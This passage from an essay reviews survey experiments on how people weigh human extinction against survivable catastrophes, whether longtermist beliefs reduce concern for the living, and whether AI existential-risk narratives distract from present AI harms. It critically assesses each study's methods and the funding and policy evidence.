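Some participants saw only the plain question. Others, chosen at random, also read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. A third group read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. In a fourth version the catastrophe killed zebras, and in a fifth it made people sterile without killing them. The team also gave the plain and happy-future versions to Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most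 important cause.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |

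The percentages are shares of those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The British sample had 1,251 people and the US sample had 855. The pattern is much the same in both, although the US result for sterility could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. In a blog post with the same title, Schubert (2019) adds that lay views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it.

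The answers are weak evidence on whether concern for nearer victims falls. The reminder makes extinction seem worse but doesn't make the other catastrophe seem any better, so a participant who changes her mind may still think 6.4 billion deaths exactly as terrible as before. The happy-future version also has participants assume a full recovery and a world better "in every conceivable way", though people dispute both.

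Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans in March 2024 to rank eight aims for society. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of car crashes and transport. Car crashes were the only other item about a deadly risk, so people were not simply putting nearby deaths ahead of distant ones.

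Participants also thought extinction was probable enough to matter. The median American put its probability within a hundred years at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how probable extinction would have to be this century to become society's very highest priority, the median answer was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants.

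The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made them set a lower bar for extinction, with a median of 9.5 per cent compared with 20 per cent for the others, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and three other problems than the others did. In a second experiment, with 568 people, half received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which didn't change their priorities either.

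Neither attempt to make people take extinction more seriously drew support away from healthcare or schools. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but this is doubtful because the average rating among people without the intervention differed between their two experiments. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), it was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. Either the samples or the surveys around the question evidently differed in some way.

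Coleman and colleagues did not compare extinction with disasters that humanity would survive, though they recommend doing so. Their list had no war or pandemic that kills millions, so the study can't show whether people would neglect such a disaster to prevent extinction.

### Do people who care about the far future care less about the living?

In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) looked for people who already hold longtermist beliefs. Their six studies had 4,032 participants in total. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with statements about protecting people 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. The researchers classed someone as a longtermist if they scored at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones. About a quarter qualified.

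Participants also sorted people, animals and other things into circles of moral concern, scored from 0 (outside the circle) to 3 (the innermost). In the first main study, longtermists rated a person living 100,000 years from now 1.35 on average, compared with 0.59 among other participants. They also rated present-day outsiders and marginalised groups higher, at 1.74 compared with 1.53.

Across all six studies, longtermists showed more concern for the present than other participants did. The difference was 0.37 of a standard deviation, which puts the typical longtermist above roughly 64 per cent of the others. It was not statistically significant in one study, but it reappeared when the researchers repeated that study with more than twice as many people.

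This is decent evidence against the idea that people with longtermist beliefs are cold towards the living. However, the questions let people express concern for everyone without having to choose. Someone who tends to give high ratings would also look generous to both present and future people, and the studies did not rule this out. Syropoulos and colleagues point out that their longtermists need not belong to the longtermist movement, and might favour future people if they had to choose. They also cite research on people who have acted on related beliefs by taking the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. These people often have wider moral circles too, though not all of them are longtermists.

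The same three researchers later ran a study in which people had to choose (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025, *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*). Some participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child might cut herself, then read that harm is harm whether it happens in a week or a century. Others imagined running a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech for it. A control group did neither.

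In the first experiment, 1,582 Americans could express as much concern as they liked. Both exercises increased concern for future people, and the committee exercise also increased concern for present-day outsiders. In the second, 1,588 Americans each had 100 points of "moral concern" to divide, so giving more to future people meant giving less to others.

| Average points given to | Control group | Broken glass | Committee |
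|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Future generations, and lifeless things such as rocks | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

The extra points for future generations came from family and friends. The points for strangers, which is what the victims of a distant pandemic would be to most people, did not change. The third experiment repeated the broken-glass exercise with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Future generations gained one point, people close to the participant lost about two, and strangers again stayed the same.

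Law and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to take concern away from strangers because they see strangers, like future generations, as vulnerable. The effects are small, though, and the researchers measured them minutes after telling people that future lives have as much value as ours. In the first two experiments, fewer people completed the committee exercise than the other exercises, probably because some gave up, so those who remained may have been unusually willing. The exercises are also about harming future people in general, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to accept that preventing extinction matters more than saving millions of lives.

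Most people are far from accepting this view. Across 15 studies, *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found that participants gave future generations less concern than present-day outsiders and nature. This was true even of participants who cared deeply about all future generations, and when concern for one group had to come at the expense of another. Among the public, then, concern for future people is unlikely to crowd out concern for the living. The few who choose careers or make grants because of extinction hold quite different views, as the 86 per cent in Schubert and colleagues' survey indicates, and the complaint about priority is mainly about them.

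### The distraction argument

The dispute over priorities is sharpest in AI policy. Critics argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI is causing now, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. An opinion piece in *Scientific American* accuses AI companies of using the phrase "existential risk" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are milder in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that they also take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken efforts to govern AI.

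The complaint can also be about whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) quotes one of its own authors' criticism that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also reports the UK House of Lords' view that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out.

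Critics of this kind do care about mass-casualty events. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if someone built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system. It argues that flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause this than superintelligent ones. Dividing the risks of AI into present harms and extinction leaves out disasters on that scale.

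Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the distraction argument in premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
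2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Their reconstruction is useful because it turns a vague accusation into testable claims. Survey experiments can test the part about whether concern about extinction makes the public worry less about nearer harms. That part matters because politicians and companies presumably find it easier to neglect a harm if the public stops worrying about it.

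### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI threatening humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

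The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce their worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines were also slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms. Participants in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and the two as about equally serious if they happened.

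One result pointing the other way came from the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

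These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers dismiss bias or job losses. The paper's title claims more than that, though Hoes and Gilardi's summary says only that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction. They measured opinions just after participants read the news once, and someone who has read such headlines every week since 2024 might respond differently. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose.

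### Where laws and money go

Swoboda and colleagues examine all four effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better, and that investment led to fears of extinction, not the reverse. They argue that technology executives are prominent because they were already powerful, and that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped Gemini from generating certain images after it produced historically inaccurate ones.

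In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which suggested that concern about catastrophe had not displaced concern about nearer harms. That evidence is weaker now. A year later California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, and a critic could fairly cite it as a sign that lawmakers' attention has shifted toward them. But the law's threshold is only 50 people, so concern about very large disasters has also produced some protection for the victims of much smaller ones.

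Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that rules made for one kind of harm can help with another. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

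Their verdict is fair for much of what appears in the press, but part of the evidence behind it is weak. They cite a 2023 analysis showing that, while fears of extinction spread, Google searches about AI ethics grew or held steady and AI ethics organisations kept their funding. But interest in AI as a whole was rising sharply, so work on present harms could have grown and still received less attention and money than it would have without those fears. The four effects they consider also leave out grants and careers. A foundation could move half its budget from flood defences to AI safety without involving any executive, company or politician.

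Figures on total funding don't settle this either. By Balwit's estimates, longtermists give a small fraction of what other philanthropists spend on climate change, so they could hardly have diverted much of that money. But they could still make a large difference in a small field that depends on a few donors.

People who say that preventing extinction deserves more or less money have a badly mistaken idea of what it gets now. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study thought the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, and wanted it to spend 11 per cent. Two per cent would be around two trillion dollars a year, roughly ten thousand times Balwit's figure for longtermist giving, though government spending on things like nuclear safety might reasonably count as well.

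A better test would follow funders over time and compare the grants of those who made extinction a priority with the grants of similar funders who didn't. It would have to include funders with the dual focus that Beckstead recommended, since concern about extinction could lead a funder to spend more on pandemics that kill hundreds of millions. It would also have to track researchers' career choices, because someone who leaves malaria research to work on AI safety may still give malaria patients the same high score in a survey.

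Even complete grant records would not show why funders gave money, unless a funder stopped giving after changing its mind about the link to extinction.

In a 2015 note, Tomasik explained that he had withdrawn his support for preventing disasters because his view of the far future had changed. He is one person, and his values are unusual, but public accounts of such a change are rare.
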